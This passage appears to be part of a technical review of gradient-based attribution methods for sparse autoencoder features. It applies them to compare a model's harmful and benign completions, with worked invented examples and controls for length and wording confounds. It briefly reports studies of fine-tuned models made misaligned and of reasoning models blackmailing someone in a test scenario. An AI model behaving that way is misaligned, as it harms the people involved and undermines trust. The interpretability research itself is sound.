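The factor $g \cdot d$ is the change in the loss for each unit added along the feature's direction. It is negative if strengthening the feature makes the completion more likely. The other factor is how far above its average the feature is on this prompt. The minus sign appears because ablation moves the activation from its present value back to the average. A positive score means ablation would raise the loss, so the feature supports the completion. If $g \cdot d$ is −0.05 and the feature is 5 units above average, the score is 0.25, and ablation should multiply the completion's probability by about $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78.

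Using the gradient saves compute because one backward pass, which developers already use in training, produces $g$ for all the prompt tokens at once. The pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through every later layer, including attention. Each feature then requires only a couple of dot products. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt tokens, then subtract the score for a second completion.

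The direct contribution is a special case of this estimate. When the SAE describes the final residual stream, the output is the logit difference $z_a - z_b$, and the normalisation scale $\sigma$ is held fixed, the gradient is $(u_a - u_b)/\sigma$. The estimated drop when a feature goes to zero is then exactly its direct contribution. In a middle layer, the backward pass replaces $u_a - u_b$ with a vector that accounts for the later layers' effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by carrying the unembedding vector backwards through simplified versions of the layers to get an "effective target" at each position, then scoring a component by its dot product with that target.

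### What the score compares a feature with

The invented numbers below show the possible combinations of signs for an answer that suggests robbing a bank.

| Feature | $g\cdot d$ | $(a-\bar a)\cdot d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick money | −0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Legal work | 0.08 | −3 | 0.24 |
| Caution | 0.04 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Violence | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

"Quick money" and "caution" are both unusually strong, but only "quick money" supports the answer, while "caution" works against it. Strengthening "legal work" would make the robbery answer less likely, but the feature is 3 units below its average, so its score is positive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the highest scores as belonging to active directions with strongly negative gradients, but the formula gives the same result when both signs are reversed. It can therefore detect a gate like those in the Gemma experiment, which would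 make no direct contribution once its activation fell to zero.

A zero baseline would lose that information, and it has a bigger problem with raw projections such as $a \cdot d$. Average activations in a language model are usually far from zero, so a direction might have a projection of 12 on ordinary text and 13 on this prompt. A zero baseline multiplies the gradient by 13, so the feature could rank near the top on every prompt, while a mean baseline multiplies it by 1. The mean baseline also keeps the step short, which makes a straight-line approximation safer. But if the harmful answer would be impossible without the 12 units that are also present on ordinary text, only the zero baseline will count them.

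The choice between zero and the average matters less for SAE activations, because a feature that is inactive on most text has an average close to zero. Kramár and colleagues instead use the activation from a reference prompt as the baseline. To study how a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain", they substitute activations from the same text about Beijing and China. This guarantees a value that the model actually produces, unlike zero or the average. Kramár and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to zero and mean ablation but don't test this. When a harmful and a benign answer share one prompt, there is no natural reference prompt, so the average over other text is easier to use.

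### A gradient alone shows what could cause an output

The "violence" feature has by far the most negative gradient in the table, so adding one unit of it would increase the likelihood of the robbery answer more than adding one unit of any other feature. But the feature is at its average level on this prompt, so ablating it would change nothing and its attribution score is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using the gradient to choose features to steer with and attribution to estimate what caused a completion.

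Experiments on input tokens give some idea of how much multiplying the gradient by the input helps. Jantsch and colleagues used several methods to rank the tokens of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then deleted either the top tokens or everything else and measured the probability of the correct next word. The score is higher when keeping the top tokens preserves that probability and deleting them lowers it. On reading-comprehension questions, a random ranking scored 1.8, the gradient alone −3.3 and the gradient times the input 29.2. On short factual prompts, the gradient alone scored slightly higher than the product, 10.8 against 8.7. These results suggest that the product is usually better but still crude, though they cover input tokens rather than internal features.

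### With or without the SAE's encoder

In their derivation, Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that they ignore the SAE's encoder for simplicity and instead project the model's activation onto each feature's direction. This projection can differ from the feature activation that the SAE computes because the directions in a large dictionary overlap.

Suppose the SAE reconstructs an activation of (4, 0) using only feature A, whose direction is (1, 0), and sets feature B, with direction (0.6, 0.8), to zero. The activation's projection onto B is still 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. If B's average projection is 0.4 and $g \cdot d$ is −0.1, B gets a score of 0.2 even though the SAE set it to zero. This score may come only from B's overlap with A, or it may correct an error if the encoder wrongly left B out. Features with similar directions will tend to get similar scores, so a list of the top 100 features may contain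 fewer than 100 separate causes.

The alternative is to use the SAE's own activations. Simply replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction would change the model's output, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, avoids this with a standard programming trick. If $x$ is the original activation and $\hat x$ the reconstruction, the model continues with

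$$\tilde x = x + \hat x - \mathrm{sg}(\hat x)$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of $\hat x$ cancel and the model runs as before. In the backward pass, the copy inside sg is constant, so the gradient reaches the features through the other copy. Since $\hat x$ is a sum of activations times directions, the gradient for feature $i$ is again $g \cdot d_i$. The two approaches therefore share the gradient factor and differ only in how they measure activity. Elimadi multiplies the gradient by the change in the SAE activation between two prompts, so a feature that is inactive on both prompts gets a score of zero.

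Elimadi applied this to GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to choose the correct name from two. Of the SAE's 12,288 features, 1,612 were active at the relevant positions. Forty-eight of these accounted for half of the total absolute attribution, and 343 accounted for 90%. A short list of top features can therefore leave out many small contributions.

### From attribution patching to whole completions

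Researchers used similar expansions in the 2010s to decide which parts of a neural network to prune. In 2022, Neel Nanda proposed the language-model version, called attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. Syed and colleagues used it in 2023 to score the connections between components and so find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues then applied gradient-based estimates to SAE features and assembled the features into feature circuits for behaviours such as matching a verb to its subject.

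Templeton and colleagues searched for the features behind an answer using the gradient of a difference between two tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", and Gao and colleagues also used contrasts between tokens to search their SAEs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the pair of tokens with the loss on a whole completion, so the score doesn't depend on one choice of opening word. They note that the same features recur across tokens and prompts, so their scores can be averaged to reduce noise, an advantage over older saliency maps, which score the pixels or words of a single input.

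### When the gradient is flat

Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the plateau of a sigmoid as an example of where their approximation is poor. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and levels off at both ends. Its value is 0.9975 at an input of 6 and 0.5 at an input of 0, so moving the input from 6 to 0 lowers the output by about 0.50. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a first-order estimate of the fall is 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015, which is too small by a factor of 34.

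Attention layers contain this curve. As Kramár and colleagues note, the softmax that divides a head's attention among earlier tokens becomes a sigmoid when only one token's score varies. If a head puts 99.75% of its attention on the word "quick", the gradient makes a feature responsible for that focus look unimportant, even if removing the feature would halve the attention.

The loss can also be flat when the model is almost certain of a token, because small changes in the logits barely change that token's log-probability. The token then contributes little to the gradient. Logit differences avoid this because they are linear in the final logits, but Kramár and colleagues caution that they depend on the choice of comparison token.

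Cancellation also causes missed features. Suppose a feature raises an output by 1.0 along its direct path and a later layer reduces it by 0.9. The true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. This error can occur when layers erase earlier contributions, as the heads in GELU-4L do. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B for which their correction for cancellation made the most difference. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

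### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from the baseline to the actual activation:

$$-\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g(a_k)\cdot d$$

The points $a_1, \dots, a_m$ divide the path into $m$ equal steps. In the sigmoid example, the estimate is 0.35 with five steps and 0.42 with ten, compared with a true value of 0.50. Taking the slope at the midpoint of each step is much more accurate here, giving 0.498 with five steps.

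Each point requires another forward and backward pass. To share these passes among all features, researchers usually move the whole activation or input along the path together. The other features are then also weaker at the intermediate points, so a feature's score no longer describes the effect of removing only that feature. A separate path for each feature would fix this but would bring back the computation that gradients were meant to avoid. In the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues, integrated gradients scored 61.6 on reading comprehension, the one-point estimate scored 29.2, and their own method scored 74.8 with a single backward pass.

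### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues correct the two failures separately in a method called AtP\*. For saturated attention, when a query or key (the vectors that determine where a head attends) changes, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

To handle cancellation, the method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. If a layer hides a feature's effect by cancelling it, the effect reappears in the run that blocks that layer. A 50-layer model needs up to 50 extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The method then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the final score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Anyone comparing harmful and benign answers needs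 that sign and would have to recover it some other way.

The corrections are not always worth the extra computation. For one factual prompt, most of the improvement on Pythia-12B's attention components came from recalculating the attention weights. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. For neurons scored over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain first-order estimate. Their recommendation is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's method, which also averages over prompts, although they did not test SAE features.

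### Relevance propagation

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules it follows. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that originated in image classification. The rules treat the normalisation scale and the attention weights as constants, and split the credit equally between two signals that the network multiplies together.

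The rule for activation functions shows why this can help. Many models use the SiLU function, $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at an input of −1.28, so its slope there is zero. The gradient therefore predicts that setting the input to zero would have no effect, but doing so would raise the output by 0.28. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the sigmoid factor as a constant, fixed at its current value of 0.22. The predicted change is then 1.28 × 0.22, or 0.28, which is exactly right for this one unit.

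They tested the method on eight models with 100 pairs of sentences about which of two people receives an object. For each component, they compared the estimated effect of replacing its activation with the measured effect. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 using the ordinary gradient and 0.956 using relevance propagation. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Both methods required two forward passes and one backward pass.

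The 0.006 figure comes from replacing the output of whole layers, a much larger change than removing one feature, so it probably exaggerates the gain to expect for SAE features. On SAE features in Pythia-70M, relevance propagation did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps and took much less computation, but its rules need to be adapted to each model architecture. All the tests involved predicting a single token and used a known alternative prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. Treating attention weights as constants also leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

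### Learned masks

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) trains the scores instead of calculating them from a formula. Every component, which can be an SAE feature at a particular token, starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the program picks a random number $k$ of components to keep. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, then uses each weight to mix the component's normal activation with its activation on a second prompt. It then runs the model and adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original. Because $k$ varies, the training yields one ranking that works for both small and large sets.

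This procedure is closely related to the gradient methods. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update to the scores is a version of the gradient times the change in activation, evaluated on the partly masked model, and that averaging over $k$ gives a version of integrated gradients. Further training steps adjust the scores for interactions between components, which a formula applied once can't do.

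The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. A method would score about 1 if its selected components reproduced the original difference however many were kept, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure that gives higher scores to small sets that preserve the answer. On that measure, their standard method scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

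Training is practical but slower than a single backward pass. The tests that included SAE features used 5,000 steps per task. Training produces one ranking for a whole dataset, so the ranking can't explain an individual answer. The method also requires pairs of prompts, so it is hard to apply when one prompt leads to both a harmful and a benign completion.

### Attribution graphs

All these methods give a feature a single total and don't show how its influence reaches the output. An attribution graph breaks that influence into steps. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, the SAE or transcoder errors, and the output logits. Each edge measures the direct effect of one node on another.

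In the money example, suppose "quick money" has an activation of 4. Each unit of it adds 0.3 to a later "crime" feature and subtracts 0.2 from a later "legal work" feature. Each unit of "crime" adds 0.5 to the logit of "Rob" minus the logit of "Freelance", and each unit of "legal work" subtracts 0.5. The path through "crime" contributes 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the path through "legal work" contributes 4 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.4. "Quick money" therefore contributes 1.0 in total even if its direct contribution is zero. The graph shows that 0.4 of this comes from suppressing "legal work".

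*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open-source program that builds such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and holds the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed. This makes the input to each feature's activation function a linear function of the earlier features, so one backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. By default, the program traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens, but users can trace the difference between two tokens instead. It then prunes the weakest nodes and connections because the full graph is too dense to read.

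The connections are exact only for the simplified model. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. If the transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs poorly, much of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. For Claude's answer about Kobe Bryant, such a graph could show what information moved from the name to the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads there attended to the name.

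Having fewer important features doesn't guarantee a simpler graph. Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, one of which had extra training against small perturbations of its input. That version needed 276 features to account for 90% of the attribution, while the other needed 343. Elimadi then measured how many connections between heads and MLP layers it took to recover a given share of each model's performance. Recovering 70% took 1,000 connections in the version with extra training and 512 in the other. Recovering 95% took 2,000 and 16,000, respectively.

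### Features that enter and leave the selection

Graphs that link one SAE to another can also mispredict the effect of an ablation when the SAEs keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features in the next layer have encoder scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. The SAE keeps the first two. If ablating an earlier feature lowers the 3 to 2.8, the SAE sets that feature to zero and keeps the one at 2.9 instead. A standard graph, which keeps the original selection, predicts only a change from 3 to 2.8.

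Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed the set of features selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Weakening a feature by a tenth changed the set in only 19% to 25% of cases. In SAEs that keep every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change, because their activations move gradually.

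Li's correction adds the predicted change to every feature's encoder score, including the unselected ones, and then picks the top $k$ again. On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

The correction improved the prediction of the features but made the prediction of the model's output less accurate. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form, such as "likes" over "like", in 4,893 interventions. The average error was 0.285 logits with the correction and 0.146 with the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, which is lower than the error with the correction.

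The three-feature example shows how this can happen. The encoder score moved by only 0.2, but the SAE's description changed by the full size of two features. The model's activation did not change by that much, so an opposite change in the error term must offset most of the swap. Li found that the entering and leaving features together implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. The experiment kept the error term at its original value, so nothing cancelled the excess. The standard graph happened to come closer because it ignored the swap. This result covers one grammatical task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model, and it may not hold for larger ones.

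The errors grow when a graph passes through several SAEs. Li predicted the features two layers ahead by translating the change into features at the middle layer and back. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the correction. Taking one derivative through both layers, skipping the middle SAE, reduced it to 0.053. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score also avoids intermediate SAEs, because its gradient runs from the completion back to a single SAE through the model's own layers.

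## Pairing and comparing harmful and benign completions

Gradient attribution scores for a single completion reflect everything that made the text likely. In the money example, features for money, English and numbered lists would all support the bank-robbery answer, and some could outrank every feature related to crime. The same features would also support the freelancing answer, so subtracting one answer's scores from the other's removes much of what the two have in common.

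### From samples to an average

Dupre la Tour and Mossing choose prompts that sometimes lead to an acceptable answer and sometimes to a misaligned one. They sample answers from the model and pair a misaligned answer with an acceptable answer to the same prompt. A backward pass from each answer gives every feature a score at every prompt token. They average these scores over the prompt tokens and subtract the acceptable answer's average from the misaligned answer's to get the attribution difference. They then average this difference over all the prompts and pairs.

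If a model answers a prompt harmfully 20% of the time, it takes about five samples on average to get one harmful and one benign answer. If it does so once in 10,000 times, it takes about 10,000 samples. Pairs are therefore easy to collect from models that researchers have fine-tuned to misbehave. The open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), for example, had misalignment rates between about 17% and 35%. A prompt that always gets a harmful answer yields no pairs, so the method can't be used on the model's most consistent failures.

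The grading threshold determines which answers enter the pairs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main evaluation with thresholds from 50 to 90 on its misalignment score. The measured rates changed, but the trends from before to after fine-tuning did not. This is reassuring for counts of bad answers, but paired answers that score just above and just below the threshold may hardly differ in harm. Using two thresholds and discarding the answers between them would avoid such pairs.

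If a prompt has five harmful answers and fifteen benign ones, there are 75 possible pairs of a harmful and a benign answer. The average difference over all 75 equals the average score of the harmful answers minus the average score of the benign ones, so computing it takes only 20 backward passes, one for each answer.

Averaging over prompt tokens also requires choosing which tokens to include. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which scores input tokens, leaves out punctuation and formatting to reduce noise. Leaving them out when averaging features could be a mistake, because in many chat formats the model predicts the first word of its answer from a formatting token.

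### What the subtraction leaves

Because the two answers share a prompt, the prompt activations are the same for both, and the scores can differ only through the gradients.

To see this in the formula, write $c_{i,t} = (a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i$ for the centred activation of feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, meaning how far it is above its average. Write $s_{i,t}(C) = d_i \cdot \nabla_{a_t} \log P(C \mid x)$ for the sensitivity of completion $C$, which is the change in its log-probability per unit of the feature. The loss is the negative log-probability, so the two minus signs in the first-order formula cancel and the score is $c_{i,t}\, s_{i,t}(C)$. For a harmful completion $C_H$ and a benign completion $C_B$, the attribution difference is

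$$c_{i,t}\,\big(s_{i,t}(C_H) - s_{i,t}(C_B)\big) \;=\; c_{i,t}\; d_i \cdot \nabla_{a_t} \log \frac{P(C_H \mid x)}{P(C_B \mid x)}$$

This is the feature's centred activation times its effect on the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

Suppose the money prompt activates a feature for desperation and a feature for money, with these invented values:

| Feature | Centred activation | Sensitivity of harmful answer | Sensitivity of benign answer | Harmful score | Benign score | Difference |
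|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Money | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The money feature makes both answers more likely by the same factor, taking probability from everything else the model could have written, so it cancels out of the log ratio. Returning the desperation feature to its average should lower the log ratio by 0.9, which makes the harmful answer about 2.5 times less likely relative to the benign one. The two features look about equally important when only the harmful answer is considered.

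A feature can have a difference of 0.9 without supporting the harmful answer. With sensitivities of −0.1 and −0.4, the difference would still be 0.9, but the feature would make both answers less likely, the benign one more so. Reporting both scores along with the difference resolves this ambiguity.

The contrastive direct contribution is a special case. Suppose each completion is a single token, $a$ for the harmful one and $b$ for the benign one, and the SAE describes the final residual stream $h$ at the last prompt token. The log ratio is then the logit difference. With the normalisation scale $\sigma$ held fixed, the attribution difference becomes

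$$\frac{\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big)\;\big(d_i\cdot(u_a-u_b)\big)}{\sigma}$$

This is the earlier formula with the feature's activation replaced by its centred projection.

The log ratio also depends on summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) defines its target for a span of text as such a sum. Training code commonly reports the average loss per token instead, which gives the wrong differences between answers. If the harmful answer in the example has 200 tokens and the benign one has 50, dividing by length gives the desperation feature sensitivities of 0.4/200 and 0.1/50. Both equal 0.002, so the difference falls to zero. The money feature gets 0.0025 and 0.01, so it now appears to favour the benign answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe their score as estimating which direction most increased one completion's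 log-probability relative to the other's, which fits a summed loss.

### Why the model should write both answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend on-policy completions (text sampled from the model under study) over text from another model or text that researchers insert. They reason that attribution is supposed to estimate what caused an answer, and the model didn't produce the inserted text.

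There is also a mathematical reason. Let $p_H$ be the total probability of all the harmful answers the model could give to a prompt. It is the sum of $P(C \mid x)$ over those answers, and the gradient of each term is $P(C \mid x)\,\nabla \log P(C \mid x)$. Dividing the sum of these gradients by $p_H$ gives

$$\nabla \log p_H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log P(C \mid x)\;\big|\; C \text{ is harmful}\big]$$

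The right-hand side is the average gradient over harmful answers, weighted by how often the model writes each one. Sampling from the model supplies these weights. The same holds for benign answers, so with enough samples the average attribution difference estimates a feature's first-order effect on the odds that the model answers harmfully. This is much more useful than the odds between two particular texts. The identity requires summed log-probabilities and sampling at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. It fails for answers from other sources, because their frequencies don't match the model's probabilities.

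Text written by a person or another model also distorts the gradient of a single answer. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.1 for a token with 90% probability and nearly 1 for a token the model would almost never produce. A few unusual phrasings could therefore dominate the answer's score, even if they have nothing to do with harm.

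In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences into the model's written reasoning, for example ones expressing doubt or ethical concerns, and measured the effect on the blackmail rate. The effects clustered near zero for sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in a different context. Sentences that the model generated at that point in the text had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The experiment did not involve attribution scores, but it suggests that the answers in a pair should come from the same prompt as well as the same model.

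### One token or the whole answer

Researchers can score each answer in full or score only the first token where the two differ. Scoring only that token gives an exact logit difference. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to study mistakes by small open models in following instructions, maths, coding and agentic tasks. It used relevance propagation, without an SAE, to attribute the logit difference to input tokens and internal states.

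Tan and colleagues had four language models each propose the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would put the answer back on a correct path. They kept only pairs in which the model's logit for the wrong token exceeded its logit for the replacement by more than one. Only 17% to 41% of failures yielded a usable pair, depending on the benchmark. The results were fairly stable across different replacements. In 12 cases where the researchers tried three other replacements, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same.

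The first token of an answer can be a fair proxy for whether the model refuses. *SDialog* (2025) found that Llama-3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I", while its answers to harmless requests start in more varied ways. The first token was a poor proxy in *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which sampled two reasoning models on harmful requests. The vast majority of responses started with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. Yet the same paper found that changing the first token had a large effect. Forcing an 8-billion-parameter model to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", reduced its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 37% to 4%. Comparing the model's own answers would miss this effect, because the first token hardly varies between them.

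The first difference between two sampled answers may also be trivial. One might begin "Here are 10 ideas" and the other "Here are 10 ways", while the harmful suggestion, robbing a bank, comes three lines later. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that when a model is very uncertain about the next token, it is often choosing between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's". Its method finds the tokens that matter by substituting each candidate and sampling several continuations. If "ideas" and "ways" lead to harmful answers equally often, explaining why the model chose one over the other won't show why an answer was harmful.

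Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took one answer, tried the likely alternatives at every token and sampled continuations from each. On one factual question, the correct name remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token of the response, after which the model almost always gave a wrong name. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome in their experiments were punctuation marks. Scoring only the first token where two completions differ, or skipping punctuation, could therefore miss the token that decides the outcome.

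Scoring the whole answer avoids having to find the decisive token, and it includes a feature's effects on every later word. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) compared the two options and found that attribution was largest at the first one or two generated tokens, then declined. Steering the model with a vector computed from the whole answer still shifted the target tokens' logits more than using a vector from the first token, the last token or the first five, though all four vectors shifted them in the same direction. However, differences in style and length also affect whole-answer scores.

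### Features that arise after the answers diverge

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score covers only the activations on the prompt. Suppose the prompt leaves the model evenly balanced and a random draw produces "Rob". A crime feature might then activate on that word and make "a bank", the Ponzi scheme and the counterfeit money more likely. The backward pass runs through these positions, so the score includes a prompt feature's influence on them. But the crime feature was inactive on the prompt, so it would not appear in the ranking, even though it shaped most of the answer.

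Comparing activations on the answers would reveal the crime feature, but not whether it caused the text about robbery or only responded to it, since it would be active in both cases. The shared-prompt derivation no longer applies because the two answers differ.

A partial solution is to treat the opening text that two answers share as part of the prompt. If the answers first differ at the 34th token, the activations on the first 33 are still identical for both, and the analysis would include features that arise during the answer but before the two diverge. Two answers sampled from scratch will rarely share that much text, so researchers would need to stop an answer partway and sample new continuations from there, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

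### Comparing prompts or models instead

Much of the work on harmful behaviour compares something other than two answers to one prompt.

| Comparison | Kept the same | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign answers | Model and prompt | Which prompt features favoured the harmful answer? |
| Harmful and benign prompts | Model | Which features distinguish harmful requests? |
| Two models | Prompts | Which features did training change? |

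*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for features relevant to refusal by comparing 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It keeps any feature whose mean activation differs by more than 0.1 between the two halves, which yields 25 features more active on harmful prompts and 50 more active on harmless ones. A feature for weapons could be among the 25 simply because the harmful prompts mention weapons. Comparing prompts can help explain how a model recognises a dangerous request, but not why it refuses that request on one sample and complies on the next.

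Guo and colleagues found that mixing prompts can create misleading associations between features and the output. They group prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens before measuring these associations. When they pooled the groups, most of the typical association between a feature and the output came from differences between groups.

They also prove that activation data alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. Natural prompts move the activations in only some directions. Given any function that predicts the model's output from its activations, we can add a term that depends only on the other directions. The new function fits the observed data equally well, but it can predict any effect from pushing the activations in one of those directions. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten dimensions,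 and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside them. A gradient avoids this problem because it is computed from the model's own equations and doesn't rely on natural variation.

Comparing two models can show what fine-tuning changed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) runs a base model and its misaligned version on the same 44 prompts, shortlists the features whose average activation changed most, and then tests which of them affect behaviour. The test is necessary because many changes are incidental. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment*, between 7% and 27% of features changed their activation after fine-tuning, but most seemed unrelated to alignment, and many tracked the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. However, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all the models.

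The comparison can also find features that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these were related to a helpful assistant persona, and steering experiments linked them to aligned behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing object that the features that changed most need not cause the behaviour, and that developers often have no second model to compare with. They expect the first problem to get worse with broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once. However, their own method can miss a feature that comparing the models would find immediately. Suppose fine-tuning raised a sarcasm feature by five units on every prompt. If the average activation $\bar a$ also comes from the fine-tuned model, it rises by five units too, and the feature's centred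 activation doesn't change. The feature could then score close to zero despite contributing to every harmful answer.

### Length, wording and format

Harmful and benign answers may differ systematically in ways unrelated to harm. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem can be when comparing good and bad reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a reinforcement-learning dataset, discarding those with intermediate rewards, and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these answers. A small selected set of features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a clustering measure with a maximum of 1.

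Nagilla and colleagues then tried to tell the answers apart without using the model's activations. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and short phrases achieved an AUC of 0.75 on held-out answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three structural cues (length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the final answer was in a box) gave 0.70, although that figure varied a lot between test splits. The good answers had a median length of 1,211 words and the bad ones 453. 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones contained a boxed answer. They conclude that their features mostly detect whether the model completed its solution.

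The clustering score and the AUC are different measures, so we can't conclude from them that the features and the classifier performed equally well. The clustering score is also inflated, because the researchers chose the features for how well they separated these same answers. A general-purpose SAE not trained on the dataset did not separate the groups at all. The results come from single runs and concern reasoning quality, but the confound is not specific to reasoning.

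Pairing answers to the same prompt only partly controls for other differences between them, such as length. Answer length can't affect the prompt activations, but it can affect the gradients. If harmful answers are usually short, a feature that makes the model brief will make them more likely and get a positive attribution difference. The score is correct in that the feature does have this effect, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a feature for harm. Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary at random but preserves any that consistently accompany the harmful answers.

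### Controls

An easy first check is to train a simple text classifier on the completions. If it can separate harmful from benign answers by length or formatting alone, the pairs need closer matching. With 20 samples per prompt, researchers can pick the harmful and benign answers closest in length. This is better than truncating the longer answer, which might remove the harmful part. However, the matched answers no longer represent what the model typically writes, so their average score no longer estimates a feature's effect on the overall odds of harm. It therefore makes sense to report both matched and unmatched scores.

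Comparing two completions with the same label is also useful. For example, subtracting the scores of a long benign answer from those of a short benign answer shows how length alone affects the scores. A feature that ranks as highly in this comparison as in the harmful–benign one probably has more to do with brevity than with harm.

Paraphrases test whether a feature's score depends on wording. A feature that favours robbery should keep its score when the answer describes the robbery in different words or without a numbered list. The paraphrases should ideally come from the model's own samples, because text rewritten by a person or another model would bring back the problem of borrowed answers. Macar and colleagues similarly generated many candidate sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted.

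Researchers can also test what activates a promising feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserted a few associated words, such as "Wait" or "But", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 configurations, the insertions activated many of the supposed reasoning features.

Shuffling the labels shows how large a score could arise by chance. Swapping "harmful" and "benign" within a pair only reverses the sign of its attribution difference, so researchers can randomly swap labels thousands of times without running the model again. Each time, they should record the highest average score of any feature, because the real analysis also picks the highest scores from a huge dictionary. If the averages were noise with a normal distribution, the largest of 2 million would be about five standard errors above zero. A top feature therefore needs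 to exceed the highest shuffled scores, which may be difficult with only 35 pairs. Shuffling can't detect a length confound, because a real tendency for harmful answers to be shorter would also disappear when the labels are random.

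## Experiments on misaligned answers, undue validation, refusal and factual error

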